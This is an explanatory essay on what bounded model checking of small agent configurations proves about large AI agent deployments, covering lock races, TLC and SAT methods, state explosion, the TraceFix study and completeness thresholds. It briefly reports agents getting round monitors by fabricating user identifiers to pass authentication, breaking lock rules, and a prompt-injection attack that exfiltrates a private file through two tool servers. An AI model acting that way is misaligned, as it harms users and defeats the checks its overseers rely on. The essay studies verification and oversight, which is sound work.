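# What bounded model checking of small configurations proves about large AI agent deployments

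## What a bounded check is and what it is asked to show

Model checking is an automatic method for finding design errors in systems whose parts run at the same time. An engineer writes a model, a simplified description of the system that a computer can step through, and states a property the system should have. A program called a model checker works through the behaviours the model allows and prints one that breaks the property, or, if there are none, reports that the property holds for the model. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson coined the term "model checking" in the early 1980s, and chip makers such as Intel and IBM later built their own model checkers (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, *Bounded Model Checking*, 2003). Researchers have since applied the method to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to do next and acts by editing files, sending messages or running commands.

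Such checks nearly always need limits, called bounds, because the number of possible behaviours grows very fast. The engineer fixes how many agents the model contains, and may also cap the number of steps, queued messages or retries. Suppose a team runs 2,000 agents. That scale is plausible, since Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working at once on a single project at the software company Cursor. The team models two of its agents, searches every behaviour of up to twenty steps, finds no violation, and declares the deployment safe. The search proves only that two simplified agents commit no violation within twenty steps. The team needs other support for its claim that the whole deployment is safe.

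### Two agents and one lock

Suppose the agents release software to a live service, and two releases at the same moment would corrupt it. To prevent this, the agents share a lock, which is a file containing the name of the agent that is deploying, or nothing if no agent is. An agent with a job reads the file. If the file is empty, the agent writes its name there and starts to deploy. Afterwards it empties the file, writes a report and waits for the next job. Each agent is always in one of four local states: waiting, ready (it has seen an empty file but has not yet written its name), deploying or reporting.

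A state of the whole system consists of every agent's local state and the contents of the file. A step is one action by one agent, which moves the system from one state to the next. For agents built on language models, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes states that record the task, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls. A configuration is one concrete instance of the system, here two agents and one lock.

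Agents run at their own speeds, so any agent may take the next step. A particular order of steps is called an interleaving. If each of the two agents reads the file once and then writes to it once, the four actions can occur in six orders. In four of these, both agents read before either writes. One of those four runs as follows.

| Step | Action | Agent A | Agent B | Lock file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
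| start | | waiting | waiting | empty |
| 1 | A reads the file | ready | waiting | empty |
| 2 | B reads the file | ready | ready | empty |
| 3 | A writes its name and starts | deploying | ready | A |
| 4 | B writes its name and starts | deploying | deploying | B |

This sequence is a counterexample, a run of the model that ends in a violation of the property. Both agents followed their instructions, but B acted on something that was true at step 2 and false by step 4. Security researchers call this flaw a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Agents built on language models are prone to it because they may spend seconds generating text between checking and acting. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study that built a benchmark of 66 tasks around this race. The study's three countermeasures together cut the rate of such flaws in agents'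 runs only from 12% to 8%.

The lock can be fixed by making reading and writing a single action that no other agent can interrupt. An agent writes its name if the file is empty and otherwise waits. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar lock in use. Sixteen agents claimed tasks by writing lock files to a shared repository, and when two went for the same task, the version-control system git forced the later one to pick another. The repaired model has no ready state, which leaves each agent with three local states and the pair with nine combinations. The system can reach eight of these, each within four steps, but cannot reach the one in which both agents deploy.

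"No two agents deploy at once" is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to refute it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, for example that every agent with a job gets its turn. The repaired model as it stands violates this liveness property, because A can take the lock, release it, report and take it again forever while B waits. No finite part of this run refutes the property, since B might get the lock at the next step, so the counterexample has to contain a loop that the system could repeat forever.

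*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes bounded checks for agents in regulated industries that run for a limited time, such as one that handles a single request and stops. Its example is a rule that any transaction above $10,000 must eventually lead to a currency transaction report. If such an agent finishes without filing the report, it has broken the rule. If an agent never stops, twenty steps without a report don't show whether it has broken the rule, because it could still file one later.

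### Two kinds of limit

A check of "two agents for twenty steps" limits both the size of the system and the length of its runs. People often confuse the two limits, partly because "bounded model checking" has come to cover both. For example, *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) uses the phrase for its study of the protocols through which agents call tools and delegate work, although the tool used, TLC, ordinarily doesn't limit the number of steps.

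TLC is a model checker for TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems. A TLA+ specification can leave the number of agents open. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues explain in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* that the user then runs TLC with a separate configuration file that selects a finite instance. TLC generates the starting states, then every state one step away, and continues until it finds no new states. It tests each state against the property and also checks for deadlock, a state from which no step is possible. A run of the two-agent model may last a million steps, but it can only revisit states that TLC has already examined. TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough* also describes a depth-first mode in which the user sets a maximum depth, and a clean result in that mode holds only up to that depth.

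Bounded model checking in the narrow sense dates from 1999. It fixes a number of steps k and looks for a run of at most k steps that reaches a bad state. The tool writes the whole search as one logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For four steps of the lock model the formula is

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ T(s₂,s₃) ∧ T(s₃,s₄) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ bad(s₁) ∨ bad(s₂) ∨ bad(s₃) ∨ bad(s₄))

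Here I means that s₀ is a starting state, T means that the model allows a step from one state to the next, and bad means that both agents are deploying. Any solution is a counterexample, such as the one in the table. The shortest route to the violation takes four steps, so with k = 3 there is no solution and the faulty lock passes the check.

Users therefore raise k until a bug appears, the problem becomes too hard for the solver, or k reaches the completeness threshold, a number of steps large enough that a model with no violation within it has none at all. Biere and colleagues report that the method beat its main rival for k up to about 60 to 80, but that in most realistic cases it cannot prove the absence of errors. The kind of limit does not depend on the specification language. Apalache, another checker for TLA+, uses a constraint solver and checks safety for bounded executions, according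 to teaching material from RISC, an Austrian institute for symbolic computation.

Alloy, a modelling language and tool from MIT, also uses a SAT solver, but it limits the number of every kind of object in the model. The user chooses a scope, and a scope of 5 covers all cases with up to five agents, five locks, five messages and so on. When a model describes behaviour over time, the analysis usually covers only short runs. The justification for this approach is the small-scope hypothesis, the empirical claim that most design errors already show up in small instances.

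So the team has to say which tool it used. If TLC explored every reachable state of the two-agent instance, the result holds for runs of any length, and "twenty steps" understates it. If a SAT-based search stopped at twenty steps, the result covers only runs up to that length until somebody shows that twenty steps are enough. Both results are limited to two agents.

Limits on queues and retries need the same scrutiny. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TLC to find and repair faults in coordination protocols that a language model has written for a group of agents. Each channel can hold three messages by default, and the model being checked treats a fourth as a violation, so TLC reports any run that would overflow a channel. If the model instead prevented the fourth message from being sent, TLC would leave those runs out of its search without reporting them.

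### Why the checked systems stay small

If each agent has four local states, two agents have 4² = 16 combinations, ignoring the lock file. Ten agents have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. For 2,000 agents, the number has 1,205 digits. Not every combination is reachable, but the number of reachable ones usually grows in much the same way. Researchers call this state explosion.

Figures from Xia and colleagues show how quickly the number of states grows in agent protocols. In two of their simplest families of tasks, where agents share locks and exchange no messages, TLC explored 525 states for three agents, about 33,000 for five and 2.1 million for seven. Adding one agent and one lock multiplied the count by about eight. If that rate held, twenty agents would have around 10¹⁸ states. The largest check in the benchmark covered 7.7 million states in 45 seconds. At that speed, the twenty-agent check would take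 about 200,000 years.

Hardware engineers ran into the same limit long ago. When Lamport and colleagues applied TLC to the memory system of a multiprocessor, the largest instance they could feasibly check had three processors, one cache line and two data values. It had about 12 million states, and checking it at first took several days. Kouvaros writes in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that state explosion limits model checking of multi-agent systems in practice to those with only a few agents.

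When agents are identical, there are far fewer states to check. If only the number of agents in each local state matters, and not which ones they are, then 2,000 agents with four local states have about 1.3 billion arrangements. TLC lets users declare such symmetries, and Lamport and colleagues mention a TLC run of about 900 million states, so a model this crude might almost be checkable at full size. But with twenty local states the count passes 10⁴⁵, and an agent with its own task, memory and message history has far more than twenty.

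### Four gaps between the check and the claim

The team's declaration rests on four inferences: from the model to the real agents, from few steps to many, from few agents to many, and from the checked property to what people mean by "safe". Evidence for one gives little support to the others. For example, a theorem that covers any number of modelled agents doesn't show whether real agents behave like the modelled ones.

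Real agents depart from their models. In the lock model, an agent cannot deploy without first writing its name. When Lin tried coordinating agents through a shared file with a lock, the agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without taking the lock. No search of a model in which every agent obeys the locking rule can find that last failure. TLC found no deadlock in any of Xia and colleagues' protocols, but in the setup that completed the most work, 8.8% of runs ended in deadlock or livelock (agents keep acting but get nowhere) because agents took steps out of order. A model can also leave out too much of the agents' surroundings. Zheng and Zhang found security violations that appeared only once they modelled two agent protocols joined through shared infrastructure.

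A limit of twenty steps can be far too low. One protocol in the *TraceFix* benchmark has seven agents producing a survey paper. The data analyst serves each researcher once and then exits. If the reviewer sends back a researcher's section, the researcher asks for data again and waits forever, and soon the reviewer and the editor are waiting too. TLC's counterexample takes 97 steps. TLC searched breadth first, checking shorter runs before longer ones, so a twenty-step search would have found no error.

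In a variant of the lock example, violating the property takes three agents. Suppose the service tolerates two deployments at once, and a pool of two slots replaces the lock. Agents read the pool and then take a slot, with the old fault left in. The property is now "at most two agents deploy at once". Two agents can never violate it, so a check with two agents passes, but three agents can violate it in six steps. Real designs have similar bugs. Lamport and colleagues describe a protocol bug whose simplest scenario needed four processors and more than 15 messages. They were working through a proof by hand, since TLC did not exist yet, and they believed that only a proof could have exposed the bug, because an instance large enough to show it would have too many states to check exhaustively.

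For some families of systems, a theorem supplies a cutoff, a number of agents such that checking up to it settles the property for every larger number. Without a cutoff, extending a result from a few agents to many is a judgement. Parakhin (2026) is open about making this judgement in *Token Coherence*. He checked a document-sharing protocol with three agents and about 2,400 states, and called three "sufficient, in my assessment, to expose all relevant concurrency scenarios". He wrote that he believed the result would hold for ten agents, but that he had not verified it and would not claim it.

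The remaining gap is between the checked property and what its writer meant. All 2,000 agents could respect the lock, and so satisfy the property, while taking turns to deploy software that deletes customers' data. Biere and colleagues regard this gap as a limit in principle, asking, "How can you know if what you wrote fully captures what you meant?" The gap tends to be wide for agents, because the properties that are easy to model concern locks, messages and permissions, while the harm people fear often comes from the content of the work. Xia and colleagues accordingly exclude the meaning and quality of the agents' output from what they verify.

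## Modelling AI agents, and testing whether they follow the model

A model checker cannot search the inside of a language model, because the same prompt can produce different text and nobody can list all the texts it might produce. Engineers therefore replace the language model with a list of actions the agent might take. Wherever the real agent would generate text and act on it, the checker tries every action on the list.

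### Replacing the language model with a free choice

Xia and colleagues write their models in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary program code, and a translator turns them into TLA+. PlusCal expresses a free choice with the words "either" and "or", so a reviewer agent that reads a draft and answers its author becomes a process that sends either "approve" or "revise". TLC follows both branches and combines each with every order in which the other agents could act. It ignores probabilities, so it treats a reviewer that approves 999 drafts in 1,000 the same as one that approves half of them. The model records that the reviewer has received a draft, but nothing about the draft's contents.

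A result of this kind holds for any language model that keeps to the list, so it stays valid after an upgrade if the new model also keeps to it.

The opposite approach puts a particular language model into the search. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each state to the language model in words, reads an action from the reply, and adds only the states to which that action can lead, which keeps the search small. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer. The result covers only one language model, one prompt format and one set of seeds, so a team that rewrites the prompt has to build the formal model again. The method also applies only to tasks in which the agent chooses each action from the current state alone.

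Some designs restrict the real agent in the same way as the formal model. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), the language model submits a typed action, a structured record of the kind of action, the agents involved and the supporting evidence. Software checks the record against a set of conditions. The agent may attach free text, but the design separates writing text from changing the system's state.

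### When a result carries over to the real agents

A safety result carries over if the model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. To state this exactly, write α(c) for the model state that corresponds to a real state c. In the repaired lock model, α throws away the agents' text, memories and files. It keeps only whether each agent is waiting, deploying or reporting, and whose name is in the lock file. The model over-approximates the real system if three conditions hold:

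1. If c is a real starting state, α(c) is a starting state of the model.
2. If a real action leads from c to c′, then either the model has a step from α(c) to α(c′), or the two are the same model state.
3. If c violates the property, so does α(c).

Suppose a real run c₀, c₁, …, cₙ ends in a violation. The model then has a matching run that starts at α(c₀), takes a step for each real action that changes something the model records, and stays in the same state for every other action. This run ends at α(cₙ), which also violates the property. An exhaustive search would find it, so if the search finds no violation, the real system has none. If the search stops at twenty steps, the argument covers real runs with up to twenty modelled actions, however much reading and drafting the agents do in between.

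Leaving details out of a model can cause false alarms. Suppose an engineer is checking that no failing build goes live, but the model omits a test that the real release script performs. The checker then reports a run in which an agent releases a failing build, although the real script would block it. The engineer adds the test to the model and searches again. Repeating this until the false alarms stop is a standard technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Because of false alarms, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort their counterexamples in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*. They label a counterexample "Model-Fail" if it arises only from a simplification in the model, and they replay others against real software where they can.

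When a model over-approximates the real agents, proving liveness or deadlock freedom for the model does not prove it for the agents. The limit on deadlock freedom is easy to overlook because TLC checks for deadlock alongside safety. A model with extra steps may have a way out of a state where the real agents are stuck. For example, a modelled agent that waits for a reply might also be able to give up and move on, while the real agent waits forever. The real system can then deadlock even though the model never does. Deadlock freedom carries over only if the real agents can also act whenever the model can, and actually do so.

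### Actions missing from the list

The second condition fails if an agent can do something that has no counterpart in the model. The model is then at least partly an under-approximation, meaning that it leaves out some real behaviour. Checking it can still reveal real bugs, but a clean result doesn't cover any run in which an agent uses the missing action.

In the repaired lock model, an agent that finds the lock taken can only wait. A real agent with command-line access might decide that a lock held for an hour must be stale and delete the file, or it might run the deployment script directly. If the engineer adds the single option "deploy without taking the lock", the checker finds a two-step violation in which A takes the lock and deploys, then B deploys without it.

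Agents can also communicate through routes that the model omits. For example, a protocol may declare a message channel from the tester to the deployer but leave out the repository where both can read and write notes. Zheng and colleagues describe an attack, first reported by Snyk Labs, that depends on such a route. An agent uses one tool server to fetch a web page containing a hidden instruction. Following that instruction, the agent reads a private file through a second server and sends the contents out through the first. Each call is valid by itself. A model of either server alone cannot represent the attack, because the two servers are connected only through the text in the agent's context.

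If the model lets an agent take any listed action at any moment, persuasive text adds no new behavior, because the checker already tries every choice regardless of the reason for it. But a model that permissive usually violates the property immediately, so engineers add restrictions, such as that the agent deploys only while it holds the lock, or approves only after the tests have passed. Each restriction is an assumption about how the agent behaves, and a message such as "The lock is stale, I checked with the owner, go ahead" may persuade the agent to break it.

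Adding the content of such messages to the model is hard. According to *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, it would require a formal language for content, rules for who receives and observes a message, a policy on truth and ambiguity, and exact rules for how each message changes the state. Older kinds of software agent stored their beliefs and intentions explicitly, so a verifier could use them. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, point out that agents built on language models have no such record. They propose translating dialogue into logical statements and checking those, but list reliable translation as an open problem.

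For each action missing from the formal model, the engineer can either add it or have software outside the language model block it. If the software blocks the action reliably, the engineer can leave it out of the formal model, and the blocking becomes part of the safety claim.

Extracting the model directly from the program that runs the agents removes some of the guesswork. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for four frameworks in which developers lay out an agent's work as a graph of steps. It defines an extraction as correct if the graph contains every step and every permitted transition and nothing else. A safety check only requires that nothing is missing, because an extra transition can cause false alarms but a missing one can hide a violation. However, for one framework the tool relies partly on names to decide which steps are human reviews, so a misleading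 name could make an absent safeguard look present. Some frameworks also allow new agents or transitions while the system runs, and the check then has to be repeated because the earlier result may no longer hold.

Teams can also test a model against the real parts of the system. *RECEIPT* (2026) does so for a protocol between agents and the programs they send commands to. Two model checkers explored every order of the modelled steps, with the program free to exit between any two steps. The model violated five of seven properties without the protocol's rules and none with them. The checkers also confirmed that useful actions, such as replying to a running program, remained possible, because a protocol that forbids everything would pass any safety check. Tests on real processes then reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders when the relevant rule was missing, and passed when it was present.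 The tests contained no language model, so they support the model of the programs but not the model of the agent.

### Models learned from logged runs

Writing the list of actions by hand takes judgement, but it can instead be extracted from records of what agents have done. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built models this way from twelve public datasets. They reduced each message or tool call to a label such as "search" or "edit", made one state for each label, and added a transition wherever one label directly followed another in some run. The models had between 7 and 43 states. On one benchmark, a single model fully reproduced the runs of four different language models, which suggests that the tools and prompts in those tasks shape the order of actions more than the choice of language model does.

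A model of this kind can combine transitions from different runs. If one run went from search to edit and another from edit to execute, the model allows search, edit, execute, even if no run did all three. But it cannot contain a transition that never occurred in the logs. Cho and colleagues also delete any transition that occurred exactly once, unless it is the only way onward. This is reasonable for predicting an agent's next step and spotting failing runs, which is their purpose, but in a safety check it could delete the one dangerous step in the logs.

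They also calculate how many runs a complete model needs. If there are r transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

independent runs are enough to see all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives about 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in one run in 10,000, the number rises to about 69,000. Such a transition is rare in a log but common in a large deployment. If 2,000 agents each finish 50 jobs a day, it will occur about ten times a day.

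The formula covers only whether a transition appears in the logs, and the deletion rule can remove one that does. If a transition occurs in one run in a thousand, and never twice in the same run, there is a 50% chance that 693 logged runs will not include it and a 35% chance that they will include it exactly once, in which case the rule will normally delete it. Testing the model on fresh runs would barely reveal the loss, because Cho and colleagues score a model by the average share of each run that it can reproduce, and one missing rare transition hardly changes that average.

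Other researchers attach probabilities to the transitions. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. Sparse logs can make a reachable state look unreachable, so *ProbGuard* adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the rules of the domain permit. Human experts supply those rules, so they again have to know what is possible. The output is an estimated probability of staying safe, with a margin of error, rather than the verdict "no run is unsafe". *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) likewise treats a fitted Markov model as an estimate, and says it must be tested to see whether the simplification works.

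*AgentVerify* (2026) combines a free-choice model with recorded runs. It represents the agent as a hand-designed machine of about 120 states, in which the language model is a "non-deterministic oracle" that may give any answer. The component with the best results examines recordings of finished runs. On 15 synthetic scenarios, it detected violations with 86.67% accuracy, against 80% for simple tests before and after each action, but the difference was not statistically significant. These figures measure how well it audits finished runs, and they prove nothing about runs that nobody recorded. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, places *AgentVerify* among the twelve with a high risk of bias.

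Logs are more useful for refuting a model than for building one. A single logged action that the model does not allow shows that the model is not an over-approximation.

### TraceFix: 48 protocols that passed

Xia and colleagues checked protocols exhaustively, then had agents built on language models carry them out. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote each protocol from a description of the task and made the repairs.

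The 48 tasks come from 16 families, including software builds, medical consultations and drug discovery. Each has three to seven agents, with up to seven locks and 24 message channels. TLC checked four main properties:

- No two agents hold the same lock.
- The agents never reach a state in which none of them can act.
- No agent finishes while it still holds a lock.
- No message remains unread after all the agents have finished.

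Xia and colleagues deliberately left out liveness, the requirement that all work eventually finishes. Protocols they consider correct would fail it, because a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting a draft.

Thirty of the 48 protocols passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The searches covered from 30 states to 7.7 million, and none took more than a minute. Messages made the tasks difficult. All nine tasks with locks and no messages passed at the first attempt, while only four of the 16 hardest tasks did. Twenty of the 29 repair attempts dealt with deadlocks.

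Xia and colleagues raised the default limit of three messages per channel to five and then seven on the five hard tasks with the densest messaging. Four passed every time. The fifth ran past a five-minute time limit at every limit tested, including the default of three. It had passed in under a minute in the main experiment, presumably with a lower message limit or a simpler model, both of which Xia and colleagues say some hard tasks needed. Saying that all 48 tasks passed with queues of three therefore probably overstates the result for at least one task.

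### What happened in live runs

For the live runs, Xia and colleagues copied each agent's part of the checked protocol word for word into its prompt. The agents ran on gpt-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Each task ran three times with no faults, three times with one deliberate fault and three times with two, for a total of 432 runs in each of four set-ups.

In the first set-up, a monitor rejected any use of a lock, channel or message label that the protocol did not declare. In the second, agents had the same tools and prompts derived from the protocol, but the monitor checked only that a tool existed. In the third, a strict mediator handled all locks and messages for the agents, so they could not break the coordination rules. In the fourth, the agents had only a shared chat room.

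| Set-up | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Average share of objectives met | Runs meeting every objective | Tool calls that hit a busy resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on channels and locks | 8.8% | 89.4% | 81.5% | 3.2% |
| Prompts only | 21.1% | 86.2% | 69.7% | 7.3% |
| Strict mediator | 4.5% | 78.4% | 44.7% | 1.9% |
| Chat only | 32.6% | 75.0% | 29.3% | 61.2% |

The mediator had the fewest stuck runs but met every objective in only 44.7% of its runs, against 81.5% with the monitor. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to tools that failed unexpectedly. An agent under the monitor could improvise, but the mediator could not adapt, so the work remained unfinished. A team that chooses strict enforcement to make its model accurate should expect its agents to complete less work.

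*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a worse case, from a study of agents that carry out transactions for users. Monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, agents looked for other unsafe routes, and some made up user identifiers to get past authentication. An engineer who lists only the expected actions is unlikely to include making up identifiers.

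The comparison of set-ups doesn't isolate the benefit of checking, because the set-ups also differ in their tools and enforcement. A separate experiment kept the monitor in place and changed only the protocol. It used 15 tasks, each with one version of the protocol that had failed TLC and one that had passed, and split 270 runs evenly between the two groups. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1% of runs with the failed versions and 14.1% of runs with the passing versions. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The 14.1% isn't comparable with the 8.8% in the table, because the tasks that needed repairs were mostly hard ones.

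One of these tasks shows the value of an exhaustive search. In the failed version, a developer could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, as the agent running the tests held the server and waited for the repository. TLC found this circular wait, although none of the nine live runs of that version ended in deadlock or livelock. Without faults, the agents met every objective. With two faults, they met an average of 70.8%, while the verified version stayed at 100%.

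### Why agents with a verified protocol got stuck

TLC had checked both that no two agents hold the same lock and that no deadlock is possible. In the 432 live runs with the monitor, real locks enforced the first property, and Xia and colleagues counted no lock violations. With chat only, they counted 879. Nothing similar enforced deadlock freedom, which depended on agents taking their steps in the right order, and only the prompt specified that order.

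The remaining deadlocks arose when agents departed from this order, which the monitor doesn't check. An agent can therefore use only permitted operations but wait for a reply before sending the request, which puts it in a state that TLC never examined. Xia and colleagues suggest keeping a counter for each agent that records its place in the protocol, so the monitor could reject out-of-order steps. But the counter could not make an agent take its next step, and even with the strict mediator, 4.5% of runs got stuck.

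The agents also tried many operations that the protocol did not allow at all. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations over the 432 runs, or about three per run. With the weaker gpt-5-nano, it rejected 2,350. Without the monitor, the formal model would have been wrong about the agent at each of these points. Stronger language models may follow a protocol better than these two small ones, but two models are too few to show how far the rejection rate would fall.

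Livelock needs a separate explanation, because TLC did not check for it. Two agents that keep sending a draft back and forth can always act, so they pass a deadlock check. They violate only liveness properties, which Xia and colleagues had left out. The figures in the table combine deadlocks with livelocks, so some of the stuck runs may have followed the verified protocol exactly.

### Simplifying a model until the checker finishes

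Five of the 29 repair attempts, all on hard tasks with retries and free choices, followed a search that had run out of time. These repairs lowered the limit on queued messages or simplified the retries in the model, while the live simulation kept the original retries. After that, the agents could do things that the model did not include.

Simplifying retries was a poor choice. Six of the deadlocks that TLC found resembled the one in the survey-paper protocol, where an agent exited before a repeated request reached it. Without retries in the model, the repeated request never occurs, so the checker finishes sooner and reports no deadlock even though the flaw remains in the protocol.

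Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call semantic drift. In the experiment with paired protocols, verification clearly helped on tasks where TLC had found a deadlock, but the results were mixed on tasks where TLC had run out of time. On one of the tasks that ran out of time, the version that passed did no better than the version that failed. There were few tasks, but this pattern is what we would expect if simplification had removed the behaviour that mattered.

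The pressure to simplify will be greater in larger systems. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies it covers applied model checking to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions. The paper lists verifying several interacting agents as an open problem. It also gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies.

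Some simplifications are safe. Suppose an agent retries a failed request up to five times and then gives up, and the counter for those attempts makes the model too large. Deleting the retries would lose real behaviour, but the engineer can delete only the counter and let the agent either retry or give up after any failure. This smaller model keeps every real run, and it doesn't hide a deadlock, because the agent can act after a failure with or without the counter. It may produce some false alarms, such as a run in which the agent retries fifty times.

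## Deciding whether enough steps were checked

If the model allows everything the agents can do, a twenty-step search that finds no violation rules out any violation within twenty modelled actions. The team still has to show that none comes later. For some models, the twenty-step search is enough to show this, but in others the first violation comes at step 34 or step 151.

### What the solver's answer proves

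For a limit of k steps, the four-step formula for the lock model becomes

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀,s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

I marks a starting state, T marks a permitted step, and the bracketed part requires a violation somewhere along the path. The solver represents each state as a group of yes-or-no variables. In the faulty lock model, each of the two agents has four local states, which take two variables to encode, and the lock file has three possible contents, which take two more. A state therefore needs six variables. A path of twenty steps has 21 states, so it needs 126 variables.

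If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no values make the formula true. This proves that no run of the model reaches a bad state within k steps, but a run could still reach one at step k + 1.

Two modelling mistakes can also lead the solver to find no violation. One is writing starting conditions or steps that contradict each other, which leaves the model with no runs, so any property passes. An engineer can test for this by deleting the bracketed part of the formula and asking the solver for any run of k steps. The other mistake is overlooking runs that stop early. The formula requires exactly k steps, so a run that violates the property at step 10 and then halts is not a solution for k = 20. Biere and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every state has a successor. If the agents finish and exit, the engineer can add a step that leaves the finished system unchanged, or run the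 check for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### The step after which nothing new appears

For example, two maintenance agents might share an hourly timer that moves each to its next task. One cycles through five tasks, the last of which restarts the database. The other cycles through seven, the last of which copies the database. A restart during a copy would corrupt the copy, so the bad state is the one in which both agents are on their last task.

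The positions are numbered from 0, and both agents start at position 0. After t steps, the first agent's position is the remainder when t is divided by 5, and the second's is the remainder when t is divided by 7. The bad state is (4, 6), so t must be one less than a multiple of both 5 and 7. The smallest such number is 34.

A check to step 33 passes because it covers 34 of the 35 joint states and misses only the bad one. The system reaches that state at step 34, returns to the start at step 35, and then repeats the same cycle. The completeness threshold is therefore 34. A third agent with eleven positions would raise it to 5 × 7 × 11 − 1 = 384.

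In general, the threshold for a rule about single states is the model's diameter, the smallest number of steps within which the system can reach every reachable state. The repaired lock with two agents has a diameter of 4, so the team's twenty-step search covers runs of any length for that model. But the diameter grows with the number of agents. In the state that takes longest to reach, every agent is writing its report. Each agent must first take and release the lock, so reaching that state takes 2n steps for n agents. Twenty steps are therefore enough for up to ten agents, while 2,000 agents would need 4,000 steps.

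Some safety rules concern the order of events, for example "no agent deploys twice without a test in between". To check such a rule, engineers add a small monitor to the model that records whether a test has taken place. The threshold must then be large enough for the model and the monitor together. According to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, simply adding a monitor scales badly and can require searching more steps than SAT solvers can handle.

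### Estimating the threshold

Finding the diameter is often as hard as the original problem. Existing methods essentially have to compute all the reachable states, as *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024) points out for digital circuits. Anyone who has those states can simply test each one against the property. Using a SAT solver to confirm that the diameter is at most i is also hard, because the solver would have to show that for every path of i + 1 steps there is a shorter path to the same final state. SAT solvers answer questions of the form "is there a path?", and the "for every" makes the question much harder.

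The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest run from a starting state that never visits the same state twice. Computing it avoids the "for every", because the solver only has to look for a run of i steps whose states all differ. The largest i for which such a run exists is the recurrence diameter. The shortest route to any state never repeats a state, so the recurrence diameter is at least as large as the diameter and is a safe limit. It is easier to compute than the diameter only when the model is written as a formula for a solver. If the whole state graph is already listed in memory, the diameter is easier to compute, and *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) notes that finding the recurrence diameter is then NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known.

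The recurrence diameter can also be far too large, as some small models show.

| Model | Diameter | Recurrence diameter |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance agents with 5 and 7 positions, on one timer | 34 | 34 |
| The same two agents, each moving at its own pace | 10 | 34 |
| Repaired lock, two agents | 4 | 7 |
| Ten agents with 4 positions each, each moving at its own pace | 30 | 1,048,575 |

When the maintenance agents move at their own pace, they can reach the bad state in 4 + 6 = 10 steps. But a run can also pass through all 35 states without repeating one if the second agent goes almost all the way round its cycle, the first agent moves once, and they keep repeating this pattern. With ten agents, a run like this can take more than a million steps, although every state is within 30 steps of the start. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* cites a theorem that the gap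 between the longest run without repeats and the distance to the farthest state is exponential in the number of state variables for infinitely many systems, of which independent agents are a natural example.

Researchers have found small diameters for some designs. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports values from 1 to 8 for published fault-tolerant algorithms in which all the processes move together in rounds. A solver-based procedure computed these values automatically, so a bounded search of those algorithms is complete once it reaches that depth. Biere and colleagues describe an analysis of circuit structure that found diameters as small as 20 for many hardware designs. Agents built on language models rarely move in rounds, so a team can't use these numbers for them. It could get similar ones by forcing its agents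 to wait for each other at fixed points, but this would slow their work.

### Removing the step limit by induction

A team that cannot find the threshold can sometimes prove the property for runs of any length with k-induction, which asks the solver two questions:

1. Can a run from a starting state violate the property in one of its first k states?
2. Can k safe states in a row, beginning anywhere, lead to a violation at the next step?

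If both answers are no, the property always holds. If it failed in some run, that run would contain a first violation. The first answer means this violation could not be among the first k states, so k safe states would come just before it. The second answer rules that out.

The proof for the repaired lock needs k = 3. With k = 1, the solver finds a counterexample that starts with A deploying while the lock file is empty, and B then takes the lock. The model never reaches that starting state, but the second query allows any safe state as a start. With k = 2, the counterexample can start one step earlier, with A deploying, the file empty and B finishing its report. With k = 3, the solver finds no counterexample, because B would have been deploying alongside A before it began its report, and that state is already a violation. The two short queries therefore prove the two-agent lock safe for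 runs of any length.

With n agents, the proof needs k = n + 1, because each additional agent that might be finishing a report lets the solver go back one more step. If the condition being proved also says that the file always names the deploying agent, k = 1 is enough. Strengthened conditions like this are called inductive invariants, and they can also cover any number of agents.

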